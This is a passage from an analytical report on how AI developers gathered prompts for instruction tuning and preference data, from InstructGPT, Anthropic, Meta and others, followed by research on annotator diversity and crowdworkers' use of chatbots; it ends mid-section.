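The entropy of these shares is 2.58 bits, the same as for six equally common categories. This figure depends partly on how broad the categories are. Generation includes advertisements, rap lyrics, essays and replies to emails, and two datasets could both be 45.6 percent generation without sharing any of these. Code has no category of its own. In the examples, a question about which programming language a piece of code is in counts as classification, and a translation into Spanish counts as rewriting.

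Almost all the prompts were in English. A language-identification program classified about 96 percent of some 110,000 prompts as English, and Ouyang and colleagues think the true share may be 99 percent or more, because the program makes mistakes. If so, at most about 1,100 prompts were spread across at least twenty other languages.

### The comparison with public task collections

OpenAI could have used public datasets instead of paying for prompts. Two collections, FLAN and T0, combined many existing datasets from language-processing research and added a written instruction to each task. Ouyang and colleagues tuned the largest version of GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) on each collection and compared the resulting models with their own on prompts from Playground customers who were not in the training data.

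The researchers gave these alternatives a reasonable chance. They trained each model on about a million examples and kept the version whose responses scored highest with InstructGPT's reward model. For FLAN, the score stopped rising after about 400,000 examples, so more data of the same kind would probably not have helped.

The contractors who judged the responses preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 percent of the time and to the T0 model 79 percent of the time, with a margin of error of four points. Ouyang and colleagues also compared each model with their SFT baseline, a GPT-3 model trained only to imitate demonstrations. A model as good as the baseline would win half of these comparisons.

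| Model | Win rate against the SFT baseline |
|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 73.4% |
| GPT-3 tuned on FLAN | 29.8% |
| GPT-3 tuned on T0 | 26.8% |

The paper calls the FLAN and T0 models "slightly worse" than the baseline, but losing about 70 percent of comparisons is a clear defeat.

The direct comparison with InstructGPT is weak evidence about prompts, because InstructGPT was also trained on preference data with reinforcement learning. The comparison with the SFT baseline is more informative because all three models learned by imitation. The baseline had fewer than 13,000 examples, about one for every seventy that the selected FLAN and T0 models had trained on, though it repeated them 16 times. The number of examples therefore can't explain why it did better.

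The kinds of task in the public datasets might explain this result. Classification and question answering, which dominate these datasets because a program can easily grade the answers, made up about 18 percent of customers' prompts, while generation and brainstorming made up 57 percent. Ouyang and colleagues conclude that the public datasets are "not sufficiently diverse" to improve performance on customers' prompts. In its announcement, OpenAI instead concludes from the same result that the data are not fully representative of how people use deployed models. The figures fit the announcement's conclusion better because they measure the mix of tasks, not how much the tasks differ. The claim that the datasets are not diverse enough to "improve" performance is also too strong, because both models trained on them did better than untuned GPT-3 and about as well as untuned GPT-3 with a carefully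 chosen introduction before each prompt.

The baseline differed from FLAN and T0 in more than the kinds of task. Contractors wrote its demonstrations for this project, following OpenAI's guidance, while FLAN and T0 took their responses from existing datasets. Members of the same team of contractors judged the comparison. Like the test prompts, 1,430 of the baseline's prompts came from the Playground. Ouyang and colleagues did not compare a model tuned only on the contractors' invented tasks, so their results don't show how much those tasks contributed to the baseline's success.

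### Code, French and false premises

InstructGPT followed instructions in French and answered questions about code, although both were a tiny part of its tuning data. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it wrote the story in French. When they asked what a list in a short program was for, it gave a nearly correct explanation, while GPT-3 replied with four multiple-choice options.

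This evidence is weak. The researchers picked prompts to illustrate the behaviour, though they did not pick among the responses, and they did not measure how often the behaviour occurred. InstructGPT often answered in English when the instruction was in another language. GPT-3 got the code question right about half the time, so the example exaggerates the difference between the models. The training data included a few prompts in other languages and about code, so the results concern tasks that were rare in training rather than absent from it.

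Andresen reports that when an interviewer asked Long Ouyang whether the training method was responsible for the transfer, Ouyang was unsure but suspected that the transfer came from the variety of uses customers had for the models. His guess concerns the variety of the customers' prompts, not the tasks the contractors invented.

Pretraining is another possible explanation. OpenAI describes its method as a way to unlock abilities that GPT-3 already had, since tuning used less than 2 percent as much computation and data as pretraining. GPT-3 could already write French and explain some code when given the right prompt. Tuning may have taught it to treat a prompt as a request, which it might have learned even from a fairly narrow set of English tasks. The paper doesn't test which explanation is right. To do so, researchers would have to tune one copy of the model on a narrow set of prompts and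 another on a broad set, then compare how well each followed instructions in French.

It is hard to predict which rare kinds of prompts a model will handle well. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, InstructGPT discussed several theories about the benefits. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that few training prompts had false premises and that the model did not generalize well from those few. French instructions were also rare, yet the model could often follow them. The researchers suggest having contractors look for prompts that the model handles badly and add those to the data.

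More prompts of a given kind do not always help. InstructGPT struggled with instructions that set several conditions at once, such as a request for ten films made in the 1930s and set in France. Yet about a quarter of the prompts in both the SFT and reward-model training data contained explicit constraints, though many of these may have had only one. InstructGPT also hedged too much, saying, for example, that nobody could accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues attribute this partly to having told contractors to reward humility about uncertain claims. If that is right, a wider range of prompts would not have removed the hedging, because it came from how contractors judged responses.

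### Losses on public benchmarks

Tuning on customers' prompts made the model worse at some other tasks. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an "alignment tax" and found it on several public benchmarks. These include SQuAD and DROP, where the model answers questions about a passage; HellaSwag, where it picks the most plausible continuation of a text; and a French-to-English translation test. The table gives scores for the largest models without worked examples in the prompt. Higher is better, and each row has its own scale.

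| Benchmark | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 64.3 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP | 27.5 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English | 38.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |
| HellaSwag | 78.1 | 74.3 | 80.7 |

The last column shows the effect of OpenAI's remedy, which was to keep training on ordinary pretraining text during reinforcement learning. This adds to the RLHF objective the term

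$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(z)\big]$$

where *z* is a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data and γ sets how much that text counts. The new term rewards the policy for predicting this text well. Customers' prompts may include few passages with reading-comprehension questions, but pretraining text covers a far wider range of material, so an update that damages the model's general command of language now has a cost. OpenAI used eight pretraining examples for every response that the policy wrote during reinforcement learning.

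The remedy recovered about four-fifths of the loss on SQuAD and two-thirds of the loss on translation, and it raised HellaSwag above GPT-3's level. It recovered only about 15 percent of the loss on DROP. The SFT baseline scored 15.8 on DROP, so imitating demonstrations was enough to cause most of the loss there.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried the simpler approach of raising β, the weight of the KL penalty. On their smallest model, even a hundred times the usual β did not fully restore the SQuAD and DROP scores, and it greatly reduced the reward model's scores for responses. Using the original GPT-3 as the frozen copy made little difference. This is to be expected, because the penalty applies only to the training prompts.

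Pretraining text includes behaviour that developers do not want. Ouyang and colleagues warn that training on this text may make such behaviour more likely on some tasks, and they suggest filtering out toxic text or adding machine-written instructions.

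## How other developers obtained their prompts

For InstructGPT, contractors mostly judged responses to other people's prompts. Several later developers had the same person write a prompt and then choose between the responses to it. The writer of a prompt knows best what it was for. But people who expect to judge the responses tend to ask for things they can judge, so someone who can't program is unlikely to ask for a program.

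### Free choice in Anthropic's data

The best-known dataset of this kind is HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. "HH" stands for "helpful and harmless", and the dataset has a part for each. Anthropic's researchers let crowdworkers, people who do small jobs online, choose the tasks (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022, *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). For the helpfulness part, they asked workers to get the model's help with any task that needed only text, such as answering questions, writing or editing documents, or discussing plans and decisions. At each turn, the model gave two responses, and the worker picked the better one and continued from it.

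This request rules out very little, but about 20 workers supplied roughly 80 percent of the data. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, count 115 annotators in the dataset, so the busiest 20 contributed about 4 percent each on average, and the others about 0.2 percent each. Chalkidis (2025), in *Decoding Alignment*, a survey of developers' documents, notes that Anthropic selected its most prolific workers and did not screen them for agreement, hoping for diverse data. Skipping the agreement test may well have preserved different opinions about responses. But selecting for output tends to reduce the variety of tasks, because most of them then reflect a few people's interests.

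For the harmlessness part, workers tried to provoke the model into helping with something harmful, such as a bank robbery, or into using toxic language. At each turn they picked the more harmful response, and the conversation continued from it. These conversations therefore tended to become more harmful, while those in the helpfulness part tended to become more helpful. As a result, the data probably contain many dangerous requests that follow a harmful response and few that follow a good refusal, although a well-trained model would mostly meet the second kind. Bai and colleagues chose this method to explore bad behaviour thoroughly and admit that it is probably not ideal for teaching good behaviour.

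The prompts in HH-RLHF include everyday questions, requests for advice and attempts to provoke the model, all written in English by workers in the United States. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe the prompts in datasets of this generation as typically simple and limited in diversity, which they attribute to the limited abilities of models at the time. They were presenting a competing dataset, but their explanation is plausible because few people keep asking a model for things it has just failed to do.

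### More prompts, fewer responses: Llama 2

Meta also had its annotators write the prompts for Llama 2, a family of models with public weights (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023, *LLAMA 2*). Each annotator wrote a prompt and then compared only two responses, a format Meta chose mainly to maximize the diversity of the prompts.

The reasoning is that annotators can cover more prompts in the same time if they read fewer responses to each. Suppose an annotator can read 36 responses in a day. At nine responses per prompt, the most InstructGPT's contractors ranked, the annotator covers four prompts. At two per prompt, the annotator covers 18 but produces fewer comparisons, since the 18 choices yield 18 pairs and the four rankings yield 144. Touvron and colleagues did not test the two designs against each other and left alternatives for future work.

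A protocol like this increases the number of prompts but does nothing to make later prompts differ in kind from earlier ones. The conversations averaged 3.9 turns, and one conversation about one task can produce several comparisons, so Meta's 1.4 million comparisons represent far fewer tasks. For the safety part, Meta told annotators to concentrate on adversarial prompts, meaning prompts intended to make the model misbehave.

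The prompts were short, averaging 31 tokens in Meta's data and 18 in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF. At those averages, few prompts could have included a contract to summarize or a long program to repair, although Anthropic had named document editing as an example. People who invent tasks for a dataset rarely seem to include their own documents.

Meta partly made up for this by adding 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets. Over a million came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, where the average prompt had 200 tokens. Touvron and colleagues first used the public data as a stopgap while their own annotators were at work, then kept it because they saw no harm from it and thought it might help the reward model generalize.

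For SFT, annotators wrote both the prompt and the response. One prompt asked for a poem to help memorize the first ten chemical elements. Touvron and colleagues found that much of the public SFT data lacked diversity and quality. They set aside millions of examples and got better results from a much smaller set of their own, which eventually grew to 27,540 examples. They also found that data from different vendors could lead to markedly different models, but did not establish whether the prompts or the responses were responsible.

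### Categories inherited from InstructGPT

A developer can also give writers a list of task types. Databricks, a data-software company, did this in spring 2023, when more than 5,000 of its employees wrote about 15,000 prompts and responses for the Dolly dataset. Later that year, the AI company Hugging Face released No Robots, a dataset of 10,000 examples written by skilled annotators. Both datasets contain demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning (SFT), not preference pairs.

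Databricks and Hugging Face both based their task categories on InstructGPT's list of ten. Databricks kept seven and added an eighth for free-form requests, which is labeled "general question answering" in the published data. Hugging Face kept nine and replaced "other" with coding. The table shows the percentage of examples in each category.

| Kind of task | InstructGPT's customers | No Robots | Dolly |
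|---|---|---|---|
| Generation (in Dolly, creative writing) | 45.6 | 45.6 | 4.7 |
| Open question answering | 12.4 | 12.4 | 24.9 |
| Brainstorming | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.8 |
| Chat | 8.4 | 8.5 | – |
| Rewriting | 6.6 | 6.6 | – |
| Summarization | 4.2 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| Classification | 3.5 | 3.5 | 14.2 |
| Other | 3.5 | – | – |
| Coding | – | 3.5 | – |
| Closed question answering | 2.6 | 2.6 | 11.8 |
| Extraction | 1.9 | 1.9 | 10.0 |
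| General question answering | – | – | 14.6 |

No Robots divides its prompts among task types in almost the same proportions as InstructGPT, with 3.5 percent set aside for code. Its mix of tasks therefore reflects what customers typed into OpenAI's Playground before ChatGPT existed. It may represent those customers well, but there was no reason to think that people were using chatbots for the same tasks in the same proportions in late 2023.

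Dolly has nearly the same categories in very different proportions. Employees wrote many questions and few creative pieces, possibly because a question takes less effort to write and to answer. When a task needed a passage, they took it from Wikipedia, so the dataset contains summaries of encyclopedia articles but not of meeting notes or medical letters. A list of categories ensures that each one occurs, but it doesn't control what writers do within a category, or how often each category occurs unless the developer also sets quotas.

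### Conversations about values and controversy

The makers of PRISM wanted prompts on which people would disagree about the best response, so they steered the topics. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries through an online research platform, paid them £9 an hour and asked each to hold six conversations, two of each type:

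- In *unguided* conversations, participants could talk about anything.
- In *values-guided* conversations, they were to raise "something important to you or that represents your values", for example to do with work, religion, family, politics or culture.
- In *controversy-guided* conversations, they were to raise something controversial or "where people would disagree in your community, culture or country".

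A few words of instruction changed the topics a great deal. Kirk and colleagues used software to group the opening prompts by meaning. It sorted 70 percent of them into 22 topics and left the rest unassigned. People guided toward controversy wrote more prompts about abortion, gender and LGBTQ+ identity, and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. People guided toward values wrote more about relationships, job searches and religion. Those without guidance asked more often about recipes, travel and popular culture. Only climate change came up about equally often under all three instructions.

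The same people held all three types of conversation, so differences between participants cannot explain these results. Participants' traits also mattered, but less consistently. In a statistical model that accounted for the instruction, 11 percent of the links tested between topics and traits such as age, gender or region were statistically significant, compared with about 1 percent expected by chance. For instance, older people asked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked more about abortion than people in any other region.

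PRISM's instructions guide the topic of a conversation but don't suggest particular tasks. A person who follows the values instruction will probably ask for an opinion or advice rather than for help repairing code or condensing a report. Kirk and colleagues also told the models to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, to save participants time and to keep length from influencing their choices. As a result, someone in an unguided conversation could ask for a cover letter but could not judge a full one. All participants spoke English. They took part in November and December 2023, soon after war broke out in Gaza, which may explain some of the interest in that conflict.

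Few datasets include detailed information about the people who judge responses, so researchers keep reusing PRISM. *PRISM-X* (2026), for example, takes its personalization data from it. A model personalized on these conversations learns a user's tastes largely from discussions of values and controversial topics, so its behaviour when it works on that user's spreadsheets depends on how those tastes generalize.

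Annotators for Community Alignment, the dataset that Zhang and colleagues built at Meta, wrote some of the opening prompts themselves, and Meta supplied the others. For both kinds, the annotators chose among four responses. Zhang and colleagues used the supplied prompts to measure how much people disagree about the same request, and the annotators' own prompts to cover more real uses. Both kinds take up paid annotator time, so if ten people judge one supplied prompt, the developer learns how their opinions differ but forgoes up to nine new prompts.

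Accounts differ on how often users received a ready-made opening prompt. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) write in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* that this happened about 2 percent of the time. Zhang and colleagues' counts imply a much higher share. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which makes at least 25,820 comparisons, or 11 percent of the dataset's 233,319. Every conversation had at least two turns, and Meta supplied only opening prompts, so the supplied prompts must have opened more than a fifth of the conversations. Verhoeven and colleagues used a smaller English-language subset, which may explain part of the difference.

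Community Alignment adds languages that PRISM lacks. Its 3,603 annotators lived in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66 percent of the comparisons are in languages other than English. Meta recruited a second wave of annotators to add people with less education. In the English subset, Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in topics between people with at most a secondary education and everyone else. As in PRISM, recruiting different people seems to have changed the topics less than one might expect.

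### Sampling instead of writing

A developer with a large pool of prompts can select some for annotators to judge instead of writing new ones. For the first Qwen models, in 2023, Alibaba classified prompts using about 6,600 detailed tags. An algorithm then selected a balanced sample for annotators based on the prompts' diversity and complexity.

Suppose a pool holds 9,000 requests to rewrite emails, 900 to fix code and 100 about tax law, and the developer can have people judge only 300. A random sample would contain about 270 email requests, 27 code requests and three tax questions. A fully balanced sample would contain 100 of each. The balanced sample is more diverse and includes enough tax questions to learn from, but the share of email requests falls from 90 percent to a third. If nobody in the pool asked about knitting, no sampling rule will produce a prompt about it, and there will be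 no knitting tag to show that the topic is missing.

Wang and colleagues at Nvidia built HelpSteer3-Preference from logs of real use. They took general and scientific prompts from WildChat, choosing them by topic and complexity. Coding prompts and non-English prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of ChatGPT conversations that users volunteered. They used *stratified* sampling, dividing the prompts into groups and sampling within each group.

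The resulting dataset has 40,476 examples, of which 46 percent are general, 22 percent code, 20 percent multilingual and 12 percent science and mathematics. The designers chose these proportions without trying to make them representative, but within the code and multilingual parts, the shares of the languages follow ShareGPT. Python therefore makes up 38 percent of the code part, and Chinese makes up 30 percent of the multilingual part.

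Logs contain requests that contractors would be unlikely to think of, along with their context. In HelpSteer3-Preference, the conversation before the response that annotators judged averaged about 2,600 characters. But Wang and colleagues removed unsafe prompts and personal information and capped the context at 2,000 words. Logs also become outdated. ShareGPT's conversations end in April 2023 and WildChat's in April 2024, before people commonly gave models long tasks to carry out with tools. Wang and colleagues suspect that users of the early ChatGPT kept their multilingual requests simple because they did not expect much of it.

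Wang and colleagues may have damaged the longer conversations when they tried to avoid using ChatGPT's text. They had other models rewrite every earlier reply but left the user's messages unchanged. If ChatGPT had offered three titles for an essay and the user wrote "make the second one shorter", the rewritten reply might contain five titles, or none. Annotators would then be judging responses to a request that no longer quite made sense.

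Specialists judged these responses but did not write the tasks. Nvidia required relevant degrees for the science prompts, work experience in software engineering for the code prompts, and fluency in the language for prompts in other languages. A user's difficult question can therefore go to somebody able to assess the answer, so the prompts aren't limited to what their writers can judge.

### Prompts from a university catalogue

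When developers simply ask a model for many prompts, the results tend to resemble one another. To get more variety, Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, gave models a list of subjects to work through. They took the list from China's official catalogue of undergraduate programmes, which has 816 subjects in 12 broad disciplines, and kept 724 after dropping most of the foreign languages.

For each subject, a model went through several steps:

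1. In three rounds, it listed different types of question that could come up in the subject.
2. It rewrote the descriptions of these types to make them clearer and closer to real life.
3. It wrote a prompt of each type and checked that nothing was missing, such as the article in a request to summarize an article.
4. A model checked whether a language model could carry out the request at all. If not, the prompt went back for revision, up to three times.

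GPT-4 produced 27,715 prompts in this way, about 38 per subject, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V2 produced 50,929. Models also wrote and judged the responses. The two sets of prompts were spread similarly over the 12 disciplines, which Jin and colleagues take as evidence that the method gives fine control over a dataset's composition. The similarity does show that the list of subjects affects the composition more than the choice of model does, at least at the level of disciplines. But the composition may not be a good one, because a discipline with many degree programmes will get many prompts even if people rarely ask a chatbot about it.

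The catalogue covers subjects that a few dozen crowdworkers would rarely write about, but it has no obvious place for a birthday message, a dispute with a landlord or casual chat. Jin and colleagues note that a developer could organize the list around uses instead, and their examples (brainstorming, open question answering and summarization) are again categories from InstructGPT. The last check also removes requests for real-world actions, which was sensible for a chatbot but would exclude much of what people now want from AI agents.

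Models that Jin and colleagues tuned on their own data did better than models tuned on existing public datasets, including one 180 times as large. Because the datasets differed in their responses as well as their prompts, the catalogue may explain only part of the difference in performance.

### Experts and their own work

By 2025 developers were increasingly paying professionals for tasks from their own occupations. Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all hiring human specialists to annotate data, even though they had the strongest models.

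OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is the best-documented collection of such tasks, though it is used to evaluate models, not to train them. OpenAI started with the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Within each sector, it considered occupations in which most of the work is digital and picked those with the largest total wages, which gave 44 occupations in all. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience then chose and wrote 1,320 tasks based on real products of their work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan.

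This division of labour addresses a weakness of free invention, because a nurse knows what nurses have to write, which a crowdworker would have to guess. GDPval still leaves out manual work and everything people ask for outside their jobs. Its tasks also come with complete instructions, whereas people at work often have to first find out what a client wants.

Journalists have described similar projects that OpenAI had not announced. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was paying more than 100 former investment bankers $150 an hour to write prompts and build financial models for use in training. In January 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI and the data company Handshake AI were asking contractors to upload real assignments from current or past jobs, along with the files they had produced, for use in evaluation. Contractors first had to remove confidential and personal information.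 This may remove some of the detail that makes real tasks different from invented ones, as may also have happened when OpenAI anonymized waitlist applications for InstructGPT. Work that is confidential throughout cannot be included at all.

### What developers disclose

For most leading models, outsiders cannot find out which of these methods the developer used. Chalkidis examined the public documents on six families of models from five companies, up to GPT-5 in August 2025, and looked for answers to ten questions about each family. One question was how the developer selected the prompts for preference data. The table summarizes the answers.

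| Models | Earlier account of prompt selection | Later account |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Mostly customers' prompts from the Playground (2022) | Nothing from GPT-4 on |
| Anthropic's Claude | Crowdworkers wrote prompts in conversation (2022) | Nothing further |
| Meta's Llama | Annotators wrote prompts (Llama 2) | Models helped to select "high-quality prompts" (Llama 4) |
| Google's Gemini | Nothing for the first version | Prompts chosen with a view to covering safety policies and uses (Gemini 1.5) |
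| Google's Gemma | Nothing | Nothing |
| Alibaba's Qwen | Selection from a large collection with the help of tags (Qwen 2) | Nothing further |

Chalkidis calls prompt selection "under-documented" given how much depends on it. Only OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had published detailed accounts of their work with human feedback, and all three had published much less about later models. The reasons Chalkidis suggests are commercial secrecy, a shift of attention towards reasoning and agents, and the growing use of data that models generate and evaluate.

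The survey leaves out the first Qwen models on the ground that they involved no human feedback, although Alibaba trained a reward model for them on annotators' judgements and described the 6,600 tags. It also doesn't cover open projects such as those of the Allen Institute for AI, which fully described the prompts used for Tülu 3. The lack of disclosure about prompts is therefore characteristic of the largest commercial developers rather than the whole field.

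These developers may still ask contractors for varied tasks, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, or they may have switched to logs and model-written prompts. Chalkidis found that OpenAI and Anthropic do not explain in their latest documents whether or how they use human-collected data in training.

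## Studies of writers: does asking for variety produce it?

When OpenAI asked its InstructGPT contractors for diverse tasks, it assumed that people who try to vary what they write will succeed. No published experiment seems to test this directly by asking only some contractors for varied prompts and comparing the tasks the two groups invent. The closest evidence comes from datasets in which crowdworkers wrote questions about a text or reworded requests to a voice assistant. Everyone working on such a dataset had the same task, so these studies mostly measure variety in wording and style, and give only indirect evidence about variety in tasks.

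### Examples in the instructions

Instructions for writers usually include a few examples, and writers copy them. Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Blame the Annotator*, examined 14 datasets, most of them for question answering. For each dataset, they found the most common word pattern in the examples shown to writers, then counted how often it appeared in the items the writers produced. On average, the pattern appeared in 72.7 percent of the examples and 60.5 percent of the writers' items. In one dataset about time, all three examples of questions about duration used "how long", and so did 88 percent of the writers' questions.

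These counts don't prove that the examples influenced the writers. "How long" is the obvious way to ask about duration, so the dataset's makers and the writers may have chosen it independently. Parmar and colleagues therefore had ten graduate students write questions for two of the tasks, with and without examples.

| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Duration questions using "how long" | 68% | 38% |
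| Questions about who or what a text refers to, using "what is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Different patterns in the reference questions | 5 | 9 |

Ten students from one field are a small sample, but the differences are large. The duration result suggests both explanations are partly right, since "how long" was common even without examples.

Copied wording can affect a model trained on it. Parmar and colleagues trained T5, a Google language model, only on questions with the dominant pattern. The smaller version scored 55.9 on average on test questions with the pattern and 42.2 on the rest. The gap was smaller for a larger version (54.5 and 50.0), so today's much larger models may be less sensitive to narrow wording.

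Examples influence phrasing and could plausibly influence choice of task too, but these experiments did not test that. A contractor whose instructions mention a poem and a recipe, for instance, might write more requests for poems and recipes.

### A few prolific writers

Even when many people contribute to a crowdsourced dataset, a few of them often write most of it. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studies three datasets that record who wrote each item. In MNLI, workers wrote sentences that follow from a given sentence, contradict it or do neither. In the other two, they wrote multiple-choice questions about science or everyday knowledge.

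| Dataset | Writers | Share written by the five most prolific |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 22% |
| OpenBookQA | 84 | 53% |
| CommonsenseQA | 132 | 70% |

Two questions drawn at random from CommonsenseQA have at least a one in ten chance of being by the same author. The chance would be one in ten if ten people had split the work equally, so the count of 132 writers greatly overstates the variety of authors.

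Prolific writers were also easy to recognize in two of the datasets. Geva and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to guess who had written each item. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored between 0.76 and 0.91 for CommonsenseQA's top five writers and 0.8 for the person who wrote 24 percent of OpenBookQA. For MNLI's top writers, it stayed below 0.5.

The researchers then tested whether a model could answer questions by people whose work was not in its training data. They held out all the questions by five minor contributors to OpenBookQA, trained on the rest and compared the model's accuracy with that on a random split of the same size. In five such trials with different contributors, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower. On the other two datasets, it fell in only about half the trials.

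Some writers may write harder questions than others. To test this, Geva and colleagues moved 10% to 30% of one prolific writer's questions into the training set. Accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points in OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which difficulty alone would not explain. Accuracy hardly changed in MNLI, perhaps because MNLI is much larger and depends less on a few people.

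Some of this effect may not carry over to preference data, because a writer's habits in composing wrong answers can reveal the right one, and a prompt has no answer key. But contractors who choose their own tasks have more room for habit than writers who must write a question about a given scientific fact. Anthropic's helpfulness data, most of which came from about 20 workers, is about as concentrated as these datasets.

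### Forbidding the obvious words

A developer can also ban overused words. In *Iterative Feature Mining for Constraint-Based Data Collection to Increase Data Diversity*, Larson, Zheng and colleagues (2020) collected rewordings in rounds. After each round, they used a simple classifier to find words that were overrepresented in requests of one kind, and barred the next writers from using them.

People under no restriction wrote close variants of "What is the capital of Florida?", such as "what is florida's capital". When researchers banned "florida", writers replaced it with "FL" or "the sunshine state" and left the rest of the sentence unchanged. Banning "what" forced them to restructure the sentence, as in "tell me the name of florida's capital". Writers tended to make the smallest change that satisfied the rule, so the result depended heavily on which word the researchers banned.

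Larson and colleagues compared three ways of collecting requests to a bank, such as asking for its opening hours. The first gave writers the same starting sentences in every round. The second started each new round from the most unusual sentences collected so far. The third barred writers from using certain words. The table shows how often BERT recognized what the customer wanted, by training data and test data.

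| Training data | Test: same sentences | Test: unusual sentences | Test: banned words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentences | 99.3% | 83.2% | 83.6% |
| Unusual sentences | 98.7% | 98.4% | 80.9% |
| Banned words | 99.0% | 89.7% | 97.6% |
| Mixture of equal size | 99.0% | 98.8% | 97.6% |

A model trained on the usual kind of data looks nearly perfect until it is tested on requests collected differently. The two remedies produced different kinds of variety, so the mixture did best overall. Larson and colleagues suggest that banning two words may be enough, because longer lists sometimes led to odd sentences. In another of their tests, a writer who couldn't use the word "tires" asked about new shoes for a car.

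According to a review in *Effects of diversity incentives on sample diversity and downstream model performance* (2024), banning words, suggesting words and starting from unusual sentences have all increased both the variety of crowdsourced data and the performance of models trained on it. But in *Does Putting a Linguist in the Loop Improve NLU Data Collection?* (2021), researchers collected sentence pairs like MNLI's, banned five to seven new words in every round, and found no evidence that training on the resulting data improved performance on outside test sets.

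The same procedure could work on tasks, with "poem" or "email" added to the banned list once contractors have written too many requests for them. But a contractor who can't ask for a poem may ask for a haiku instead, just as "the sunshine state" replaced "Florida".

### Contractors who ask a chatbot

All these studies collected their text before ChatGPT was released. Writers who run out of ideas can now get more from a language model. An early study, *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023), estimated that 33 to 46 percent of workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, used language models to summarize research abstracts.

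The newest measured rates of suspected language model use vary widely by platform. For *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones in July and August 2025 and recorded when people copied and pasted. They suspected model use by 8 percent of participants on Prolific, a platform aimed at researchers, and 84 percent on Mechanical Turk. They could not confirm who had used a model, and answering a survey differs from inventing tasks, so the rate among prompt writers could be anywhere in this range.

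Contractors hired to train developers' models also use AI to do the work. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that companies working for OpenAI have dismissed several contractors for this, on projects that can involve more than ten thousand people. One of these companies, Mercor, says its contracts forbid the practice. Cox doesn't say what share of contractors do it, and the work he describes is mostly judging responses.

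When writers ask chatbots for task ideas, the dataset narrows because many of them are drawing on the same source. Xu and Malkin asked their participants whom they would most like to have dinner with. Of the 46 people suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist, and Alan Turing came up six times. Only one of the other 153 participants named a scientist. A contractor who asks a chatbot for an unusual task may well get one that other contractors have already submitted.

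Checking prompts one at a time won't reveal that they are too similar to one another. *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found that summaries that appeared to come from a model kept more of the original's key terms than human ones (40 percent against 31), so each looked at least as good. But they were much more alike, scoring 45.6 percent on a measure of homogeneity, against 27.1 percent for the human summaries. In *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026), a survey of researchers, 44 of the 100 who had crowdsourced free text reported seeing model-written responses, and 14 of those 44 had noticed suspicious similarity between different workers' responses.

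Restrictions on model use reduce it somewhat. In the 2023 experiment on preventing model use, asking workers not to use a model and showing them the text as an image cut estimated use from 28 to 16 percent. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting on Mechanical Turk, suspected use fell to about 28 percent, but 29 percent of participants gave worthless responses, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy.

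### The same request to a model

Developers can also ask a model, instead of contractors, for varied tasks. *Self-Instruct* starts with 175 tasks written by the researchers and their colleagues. At each step, the method prompts GPT-3 with eight instructions, six written by people and two by the model, to generate new ones. A filter then discards any instruction too similar to one already in the pool. The process produced 52,445 instructions.

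The filter uses ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in order, and rejects anything that scores 0.7 or above. "Fix the errors in this essay" and "Fix the errors in this program" share five of six words and score 0.83, so the filter would reject the second even though it is a coding task. "Correct any mistakes my composition contains" shares no words with the first and would pass, although it describes the same task.

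To measure variety, the researchers extracted each instruction's main verb and its object, such as "write" and "story". The 20 most common verbs, each paired with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14 percent of the instructions. That suggests a wide spread, but the measure leaves out about half the instructions, which had no such verb and object. An expert judged 92 percent of a sample to be valid tasks.

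To build the assistant *Alpaca* (2023), Stanford CRFM used the same 175 seeds and a newer OpenAI model to produce 52,000 examples. The prompt told the model to write 20 diverse instructions at a time and avoid repeating verbs. A model can follow this rule and still repeat a task, because "write", "draft" and "compose" could all introduce a request for an email. It also can't avoid repeating lists that aren't in its prompt, and 52,000 instructions take at least 2,600 lists of 20. Contractors who work separately likewise can't avoid repeating tasks they haven't seen.

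In a direct comparison, prompts written by people were more varied than prompts written by models. *Measuring diversity of synthetic prompts and data generated with fine-grained persona prompting* (Kambhatla, Shaib and Govindarajan, 2025) compared two human-written sets, Dolly and No Robots, with two sets that models wrote from descriptions of imaginary people. One measure was how many times smaller the text became when compressed, since repetitive text compresses well. On all three measures below, lower numbers mean more variety.

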